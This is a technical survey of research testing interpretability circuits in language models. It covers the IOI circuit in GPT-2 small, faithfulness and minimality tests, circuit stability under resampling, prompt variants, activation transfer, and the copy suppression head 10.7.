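A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to judge without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used statistical tests to make such comparisons in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models: IOI, the documentation circuit, an induction circuit, and a "greater-than" circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

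Three of the tests are deliberately strict.

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The tolerance is 10 percentage points either side of 50%.
- *Independence.* After removal of the circuit, the rest of the model should have no information about the task. Its scores should therefore bear no relation to the full model's scores from prompt to prompt.
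- *Minimality.* Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, delete one of the new edges, and record the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times.

| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Documentation | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
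| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Disputed | Fail | Fail |

The paper is inconsistent about the disputed entry. Its main results list the documentation circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stand out from the irrelevant ones.

The equivalence failures are less serious than they look. The circuits scored higher than the full model on between 3% (induction) and 24% (IOI) of inputs, but the test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that reproduced 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would score lower every time and fail completely. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI heads had all passed the original, much easier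 minimality test.

The induction circuit did best among the discovered ones, but it had some advantages. It comes from a two-layer model, and its discovery and testing both used zero ablation, while the tests of the other discovered circuits swapped in outputs from altered prompts. It also passed the independence test, but passing means only that the test found no significant dependence, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not check how often the test would miss a real dependence.

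They then compared the circuits with random subnetworks, which they built by adding random paths from input to output until the subnetwork reached a chosen size. All four discovered circuits were far more faithful than chance would explain. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random subnetworks with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random subnetworks with 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random part of the same size from the rest of the model.

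So these circuits aren't arbitrary, but a random subnetwork is a weak comparison, since leaving out a tenth of the edges at random will usually break something essential. Oddly, in the removal tests for IOI and greater-than, replacing the outputs of the entire model did less harm than replacing only those of the circuit. This happened when the replacements came from altered prompts, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

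### More than one circuit can fit

Even if a circuit passes all of these tests, other circuits could pass them too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under given assumptions, determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

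Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can do this in different ways, such as by combining "A or B" with "A and B", or "A but not B" with "B but not A". An explanation of the network should establish which gates it uses and which neurons implement them.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and searched it in two ways. First they listed every subnetwork and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested this by setting the neurons to the values they have on another input and checking whether the output changed just as the algorithm predicted.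 This test provides much the same kind of evidence as swapping the name and location signals in the IOI circuit. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

The problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of explanations from the subnetwork search rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The problem shrank when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope for language models, because they have to use the same components for an enormous number of tasks.

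It is unclear how far this problem applies to the IOI circuit. These networks have no attention heads, and XOR has only four input combinations before noise is added, so a subnetwork has few inputs to get wrong. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who believes it disappears should show why. They also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. However, two explanations can agree on every prompt tested so far and differ on the next one.

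### Circuits from resampled prompts

Rival circuits are a problem even with unlimited data. Limited data adds a simpler problem, which is that the same method may return a different circuit when the sample of prompts changes slightly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this instability in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using IOI, greater-than and a task on matching verbs to singular or plural nouns.

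Even a single edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When each edge in GPT-2 small was ablated exactly, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact ablation is too slow for most purposes, so automated searches usually estimate the effects from gradients, with a method called edge attribution patching. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

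To see what this does to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with some prompts repeated and others missing, and ran the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

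The average overlap was 0.561, or about 72 edges in common for two circuits of 100 edges each. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 89 edges in common, for calling a circuit stable. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.799, but that figure leaves out the verb task, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

Changing the search settings could matter more than changing the prompts. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings produced circuits that matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet these circuits' overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. The seventh setting, which averaged separately at each token position instead of over all positions, produced a circuit that disagreed with the full model on 41% of prompts.

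The IOI circuits from the same Llama model also varied a lot, but they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that inaccurate explain little, so it hardly matters that they change with the settings. Méloux and colleagues tested only searches based on attribution patching, and did not resample the hand-guided search that produced the 26 IOI heads. Their results are therefore more direct evidence against quick automated extraction than against the 26-head circuit.

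Circuits can differ in their edges and still reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes repeated circuit extractions from Pythia models on the same kind of input. In models with at least 160 million parameters, 52–79% of edges were missing from at least one other extraction, but the circuits performed equally well on one another's data. Many of the edges are evidently interchangeable. The paper recommends extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in a majority of runs.

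### Whether heads are steadier than edges

If edges are interchangeable, perhaps the list of heads stays the same while the connections between them vary. That would considerably strengthen the case for relying on named heads, and for a while there seemed to be evidence for it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared a normal model with one trained with 75% of its weights forced to zero. An earlier version of the abstract listed the set of selected heads among the things that "stay stable" while edges changed.

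The fuller analysis undercuts this. Sheng and Fu took the ten highest-scoring heads from each model and got a Jaccard index of 0.666 on prompts that both models solved. But many heads had the same score, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If forty heads tie for ten places, this rule picks the same ten head numbers in both models, whatever those heads do. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate scoring method that produced no ties at the cut-off gave 0.006, about what two random choices would give. Yet ablating the weights this method ranked highest usually did more damage than ablating random ones.

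Overlap between groups of connections was also low, at 0.163 against a random baseline of 0.155. Baselines matter just as much when the overlap looks high. Repeated extraction from a single model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 for these groups, close to the suggested standard for stability, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

Sheng and Fu compared two differently trained models, and a given head number need not have the same job in both, so their result doesn't show that the heads in GPT-2 small are unstable. It only removes a piece of evidence that had seemed to favour head-level claims.

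Weaker evidence remains for a few early heads. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) introduces a method that traces a path through the attention weights of a single run, then ablates the heads on that path and compares the result with ablating ten random sets of heads. On induction prompts, the method nearly always recovers heads 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8, which the IOI circuit also includes as previous token and induction heads. It recovers later named heads only sometimes, and the sets it finds can pass the ablation check without those later heads.

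## Changing the prompt

All the tests so far used prompts like those on which researchers first found the circuit. A harder test is to change the prompt in a way that should matter if the description of the circuit is right. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the final clause about John, so that both names were repeated. This should interfere with a circuit that works by detecting the repeated name. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of the prompts, up from 0.7%.

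When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of prompts, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

The description therefore predicted a real weakness, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. It also predicted more failure than occurred. The three-step algorithm discards every name that occurs twice, and both names do here, so it has no name left to output. But the model still preferred "Mary" on more than three quarters of the prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads were now attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and said that this went beyond their analysis.

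### Prompts on which the circuit outscores the model

Wang and colleagues measured only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on them too. They used two variants of the task, with 200 prompts for each:

- *DoubleIO* puts "Mary was happy" between the opening clause and "John gave a drink to".
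- *TripleIO* adds a further sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", at the same place.

"IO" stands for the indirect object, the name that should come next. Faithfulness here is the circuit's average divided by the full model's, so a perfect score is 1.

| Measure | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
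| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model's performance fell sharply as "Mary" was repeated, but the circuit's hardly changed. On TripleIO, the circuit favored the right name about 2.6 times as strongly as the model did. Nainani and colleagues had expected the circuit to choose "John" there, because they took the algorithm to suppress whichever name occurs most often. That reading is generous, since the published algorithm would discard both names. On either reading, the circuit should have done badly, but it did better than the model.

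### S2 hacking

The explanation lies in how researchers test a circuit. Wang and colleagues use "S2" for the second occurrence of the subject, here the second "John". The IOI circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at S2, because the original prompts contain no other repeated name.

On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following consequences:

1. In the full model, the duplicate token heads run at every position. They signal that "Mary" has occurred before, and later they signal the same about "John".
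2. To test the circuit, the researcher replaces everything outside it with averages. The duplicate token heads' output at the second "Mary" is outside it, so the signal about "Mary" disappears.
3. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads now receive a repetition signal for "John" alone, and they steer the name movers away from "John".
4. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The subject is the wrong answer on every prompt, so an ablation that leaves only the subject's repetition signal intact lets the circuit find the right answer by ruling out the name that signal marks. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking". The full model, by contrast, has to process repetition signals from both names.

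They followed the effect from head to head by measuring the ratio of each head's attention to the token that favours the right answer to its attention to the token that favours the wrong one. For duplicate token head 3.0, the ratio was close to 1 in the full model, so it treated the two repeated names alike, but it was well above 1 in the circuit. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 showed the same difference, as did S-inhibition head 8.6, whose ratio was above 2 in the circuit. All the name movers in the circuit then attended to "Mary" more strongly than they do in the full model.

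S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which is probably partly why the model still gets most of these prompts right.

S2 hacking can't occur on the original prompts because they have only one repeated name, so testing faithfulness on those prompts could not have revealed it. It is also a concrete example of the kind of exaggeration that Miller and colleagues saw in their scores above 100%.

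### The same heads with more connections

Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts, using path patching as before. They found all 26 of the original heads, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no others. The DoubleIO circuit has the original circuit's 110 edges and ten more, which carry information from the second "Mary" through the duplicate token and previous token heads. The TripleIO circuit has another ten for the third "Mary". The reported edge overlaps of 92% (110/120) and 85% (110/130) are below 100% only because of these added edges.

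This is good evidence that the list of heads is useful beyond the original prompts. Part of the agreement may come from the procedure, since Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding paths to the old one. However, they also found the old heads in separate path patching measurements.

The enlarged circuits fit the model much better on TripleIO but only slightly better on DoubleIO. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference went from 1.95 above the model's to 0.25 below it. On DoubleIO, it went from 0.60 above to 0.50 below. The new faithfulness scores are 0.778 and 0.765.

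If the S-inhibition heads receive a repetition signal for both names, something else must distinguish the names. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 does this, since it attends more to whichever name came first in the sentence. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the right name comes first, as we would expect if they are right. The three-step algorithm doesn't mention order, so it doesn't adequately summarise what the heads do on the new prompts, even though the same heads are still involved.

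### Name order and head 9.9

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that order also affects the original IOI prompts. Most circuit searches average over many prompts, which hides differences between them, but Franco and colleagues trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Whenever a head attends from one token to another, their method splits the incoming residual stream into small pieces, each being one earlier component's output along one direction that the head's QK matrix can read. It removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats these steps on the heads that sent them.

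In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits formed two distinct groups, one for prompts where the right name comes first and one for prompts where it comes second. The 15 sentence templates made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that corresponded to differences in wording. A researcher who checked only whether a circuit survives rewording would therefore form quite different impressions of the two models.

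Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups but receives different input in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that was automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" as a result. When the right name comes first, the descriptions are of vaguer cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that the model feeds the same name mover through different upstream mechanisms.

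Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The signals that 9.9 receives at the final "to" for the two orders point in roughly opposite directions, as they would if one mechanism sent a single variable with two values, "first" and "second". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had found something like that variable by searching the residual stream after layer 8 for one direction that encodes name order. They replaced the value along that direction with the value from the same sentence with its two opening names swapped. This reduced the logit difference by 141% on average, reversing its sign, and the model then preferred the wrong name on 74.8% of prompts.

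The signals at the names themselves still seem to differ between the two orders, so a single variable may not fully explain the behavior. But the evidence for that difference comes from descriptions that a language model wrote and scored, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. Only 63% of the signals they tested in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted significantly better than chance. Their tracing also stops at MLPs, so it would miss any attention heads that act through them.

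A similar pattern appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. The model reused components across languages, but some of the signals between them were language-specific. A head can evidently perform the same function even when the information that directs it changes.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

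Faithfulness won't reveal whether a circuit combines several mechanisms, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing tasks. Their tasks included addition and entity binding, which asks the model to recall which object is where. For example, an entity binding prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". The researchers ran a standard automated search on addition prompts, on entity binding prompts, and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of edges each time.

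The table gives faithfulness for Llama 3.1 8B. On this version of the scale, a model with everything ablated scores 0, so a circuit that does worse scores below 0.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity binding circuit can do the other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does both tasks at least as well as the single-task circuits. It is mostly a combination of the two, with 28% of its edges occurring in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit.

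Circuit searches that score edges average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. An edge that matters a great deal on half of the prompts still gets a high average, so it stays in. The search returns a single circuit without checking whether the prompts share a mechanism. A circuit can therefore score well on a set of IOI prompts whether the model uses one mechanism for all of them or different mechanisms for different prompts.

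### Variants of a single task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether this happens when a dataset contains only one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter. For IOI, for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on comparable variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to carry over if its faithfulness was lower than the native circuit's by more than sampling noise could explain.

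| Task | Pairs of variants | Carried over both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

These totals cover three models, and not every model did every task. About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task. Some failures on that task were large. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

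The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, and four of them are IOI pairs. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. If a harder variant requires all the parts that an easier one uses and some extra ones, the harder variant's circuit will work on both, but the easier variant's circuit will work only on the easier variant. Rai and colleagues saw this with addition, where the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two. The DoubleIO circuit has the same relation to the original IOI circuit, and it would be odd to call those two mechanisms unrelated.

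On the other hand, the rule for failure may be too lenient, because it counts only scores that are too low. The original IOI circuit scored 2.586 on TripleIO, badly misrepresenting the model, but a rule like this would count it as a success. Some of the 43 successes could be similar exaggerations.

None of the seven IOI pairs that Rai and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small carried over both ways. This and Nainani and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads reappear can both be true. Rai and colleagues' circuits are sets of edges, and losing a few necessary edges can stop a circuit from working even if it still contains the right heads. Their variants also differ more from the original sentences. How far a circuit "generalises" depends on whether we mean the heads, the connections or the score.

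Sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated sequence, is the only task in which every pair carried over in both directions. Researchers commonly use it to study induction heads. The sample is small, with nine successes from three variants in three models, but the result fits the idea that induction depends less on the details of the prompt than choosing between names does.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits, so that each group gets its own circuit. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, the method separated the tasks cleanly. Within a task, it separated most examples in the seven pairs where neither circuit carried over to the other member of the pair. For the remaining pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method can suggest where mechanisms differ but can't establish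 that they do.

### Moving a head's output to a different prompt

A researcher can also change the prompt around a single head. If a head carries the instruction "add", then moving its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model lean towards the sum. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses this activation transfer as the last of four tests for a claim about what a head does:

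- *Necessity*: ablating the head harms the behaviour.
- *Decodability*: a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- *Same-prompt repair*: putting the head's original output back undoes the damage from the ablation.
- *Transfer*: the head's output changes which computation the model performs on a different prompt.

Quirke selected heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using short questions on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The clearest example is clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 15% as probable as before. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486. Information about the task could be read from the heads. Restoring the output of the most important one, the first head in the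 first layer, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

Many papers would by now have called it a time-arithmetic head, but the transfer test adds a further check. Suppose the target prompt asks for the time 3 hours before 7 o'clock, where the answer is 4. Quirke's main test would take the head's output from a prompt that asks for the time 3 hours *after* 7, insert it into the run on the target prompt, and measure whether "10" becomes more probable. The control would instead use the head's output from another "before" question with a different answer. Both prompts then use the same operation, so a change of operation can't explain any rise in the probability of that other answer.

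In the real experiment, moving the head's output from the addition prompt to the subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209. The control raised it by 1.338. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of "add". Related and even impossible answers also became more likely, so the head was carrying something broad about the source prompt. That isn't very surprising for a first-layer head, which can read only the prompt's tokens, not the results of earlier attention.

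None of the heads or groups of heads that Quirke tested produced a clean transfer. Eight of the representative cases had passed the first three tests, with repair of at least 80%. In five of these, moving the output had almost no effect or shifted the answer in the wrong direction. In the other three, the effect was too broad to count as a clean transfer.

To check whether this test can detect a transferable computation when there is one, Quirke tried it on a function vector, which is an average internal state from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples. Adding the vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero. The head experiments were of this second, harder kind, because a subtraction prompt already specifies the task.

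A small model trained from scratch on addition and subtraction gave one positive result under those harder conditions. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact internal signal for the operation. Moving that signal made the model follow the other operation 94% of the time, compared with at most 33% for random controls. The other two runs never formed a strong signal of this type, so they provided no test of the method. Even in the successful run, the signal was in the residual stream, not the output of an attention head.

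A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the computation, because the instruction might be spread over several heads, or other parts of the model might override it. Quirke also ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type and no complete set of confidence intervals. The results do show that a head can pass the first three tests and still give no sign of carrying a reusable operation.

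By this standard, the evidence for the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small is unusually good, since Wang and colleagues reversed the model's preference by moving the heads' output from one sentence to another. However, all the sentences came from the same templates, so this was only a mild version of the test.

### Successful transfers that mislead

Moving a head's whole output can transfer more than intended. One remedy is to move only one direction within the output, as Makelov and colleagues did for name order, but they also showed how this can make an uninvolved component look important.

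Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$ and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output comes entirely from the third unit, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is connected but always zero.

Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching the third unit turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5, as it should. But patching along the diagonal between the first two units gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is

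$$2 \times 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The result is the same, although the third unit never changed. The patch used the first unit's variation, which normally has no effect, to activate the normally inactive second unit.

The same thing happens on the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little. Swapping its entire activation with that from a sentence in the other name order increased the logit difference by 8%. Yet patching one direction within the MLP, found by an automated search, reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Most of this reduction depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the MLP's output by itself, and without that part the reduction was only 13.5%. Under the same check, the effect of the residual stream direction for name order fell much less, from 141% to 127.5%.

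Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. An automated search that rewards any change in the answer is therefore likely to find one. They recommend looking for further evidence that the model uses a direction on ordinary inputs, for example by removing the part of the direction that can't reach the output and checking whether the effect remains.

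## Following the same heads into other tasks and ordinary text

If a name mover head does move names, its behaviour should also be recognisable in text unrelated to the example of Mary and John at the store. Researchers have checked this by looking for the same heads in the circuits of other tasks, and by examining individual heads on large samples of ordinary text.

### Heads that two tasks share

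*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) reports the best-known favourable result. It compares GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit with the model's circuit for Colored Objects, a task that asks for the colour of one of several objects, and finds that 78% of the attention heads are the same. In both tasks the model has to pick one of several candidates in the prompt and repeat it, so this overlap is roughly what we'd expect if the heads do general selecting and copying.

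Li and Subramani (2026) cite this result in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* but point out another possible explanation. Two tasks may share a head because they use the same algorithm, or because the model needs that head for almost everything.

To separate these possibilities, they tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of the prompts. They then set the whole circuit's output to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

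Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is removed. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B,$$

the damage from removing its own circuit minus the average damage from removing the other five. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and 58 on average without somebody else's, the gap is 2 points, and calling the first one "the addition circuit" tells us very little.

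The circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, and 78.4% with RelP, another scoring method. Removing a circuit usually did more damage than removing random components of the same kinds, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP.

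Circuits of individual MLP neurons behaved in the opposite way. The neurons in a task's circuit covered only about 4% of the typical prompt's circuit, yet the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they repeated all these experiments with mean ablation.

### How much of this is about heads

The circuits in this experiment contain MLP blocks as well as heads, and the MLP blocks probably account for much of the result. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that we can learn hardly anything specific about a task from which heads matter for it. For each model, the table gives the share of heads in the circuits, as a range across the six tasks, and the average gap.

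| Model | Heads in circuit, EAP-IG | Gap, EAP-IG (points) | Heads in circuit, RelP | Gap, RelP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0–17% | 0.4 | 39–81% | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0–5% | 1.1 | 38–73% | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51–74% | −0.6 | 47–82% | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 53–70% | 0.2 | 44–75% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63–71% | 2.7 | 61–82% | −1.0 |

With EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads, so this experiment provides no evidence about Gemma's heads. The circuits look interchangeable because switching off nearly every MLP block should ruin performance on any task.

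The Llama and Qwen circuits are harder to dismiss, since more than half of their components are heads and the gap is still close to zero. But ablating these circuits also removes many MLP blocks, including all 28 in the case of Llama-3.2-3B's addition circuit. Once the loss of those blocks has collapsed accuracy, ablating a head that matters for only one task can't lower it further. A fair test of the heads would ablate them and leave the MLP blocks intact.

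I think the Gemma results with RelP are weak evidence at most that circuits with more heads are more specific, because the Llama and Qwen circuits found with RelP have just as many heads and show no gap.

Li and Subramani also looked at the 17 components that belong to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head is an attention sink, meaning it puts most of its attention on the start of the text regardless of content. The other two attend to the tokens that matter for whichever task the model is doing. They seem to have a general-purpose role in selecting relevant tokens, although Li and Subramani call the evidence preliminary.

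Addition was a partial exception to the general lack of specificity. Removing only the components that appear in every addition prompt's circuit, but not in every prompt's circuit for the comparison task, eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the equivalent set harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

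They also found that EAP-IG and RelP produced circuits for the same task with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So a high overlap between tasks may partly reflect what the scoring method tends to pick. The 78% overlap for IOI and Colored Objects would be more informative if compared with the figure for an unrelated task, found in the same way.

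### Heads that are right about only part of a task

A head can also be useful for only part of a task. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models close parentheses in short lines of code. Each prompt needed one, two, three or four closing parentheses, and each of these four answers is a single token. They converted each head's output directly into scores for the four tokens and counted how often the correct token scored highest.

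In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of the 1,024 heads were right at least 70% of the time for at least one of the four lengths. Of these, 27 reached 70% for only one length, six for two, and one for all four. The one that reached it for all four, in layer 30, was right nearly every time, while the full model averaged 96%. This head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open.

The other heads may be less specialised than they seem. A head that always favours a single ")" would score 100% on the prompts that need one and zero on the rest without keeping track of anything. A researcher who tested only the one-parenthesis prompts could not have told this head from the good one in layer 30, and could easily have called both "parenthesis-closing heads".

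The ranking was still useful. Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads and neurons by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% in some models.

### The negative name mover becomes a copy suppression head

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the best example of a head being renamed after someone studied it on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the correct name, which is an odd thing for a model to learn.

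McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, ran the model on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, and found that the head's job has nothing in particular to do with names. They describe it in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love" again.
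2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

On ordinary text this often helps, because models tend to repeat earlier words when they shouldn't. In the passage "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", the model leans towards repeating "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess". The head lowers the score for that word, which makes "passwords" more likely. On IOI prompts the name movers have just predicted "Mary", which has already occurred, so the head lowers the score for "Mary" in the same way, even though repeating the name is correct. The IOI prompts had therefore shown the head only in a situation where its usual behaviour makes the prediction worse.

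Part of the evidence is behavioural. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. All three steps were visible in 80% of the sample.

McDougall and colleagues also studied the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head's strongest match is an earlier occurrence of the same token. These figures assume an idealised input in which each position carries information about only one token, and the researchers acknowledge that the attention half of the analysis doesn't completely match how the head works.

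### What 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues then asked how much of the head the description covers. They deleted everything that head 10.7 does apart from copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with the originals. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the score of the attended token itself. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average change in the model's predictions after this treatment, measured by KL divergence, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the average change after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. The share explained is

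$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

So if removing the head's direct effect changed the predictions by 100 units, keeping only its copy suppression would reduce that change to about 23.

Most of the shortfall comes from what the head writes. Restricting only the output gives 81.1%, while restricting only where the head reads from gives 95.2%. Copy suppression also explains more when the head matters more, reaching 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head did the most damage.

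The 95.2% slightly overstates how well the description explains the head. In a passage of 400 tokens, the test lets the head read from 20 tokens and keeps its real attention to each of them, so nobody has to predict how strongly it will attend. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when or how much copy suppression occurs. The 76.9% also covers only the direct path to the output, though that path accounts for most of the head's effect on the model's performance.

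Even so, this is far better evidence for a head's name than the earlier label had, because it covers a broad sample of text similar to GPT-2's training data and measures how much the name leaves unexplained. However, it concerns only one head in one small model.

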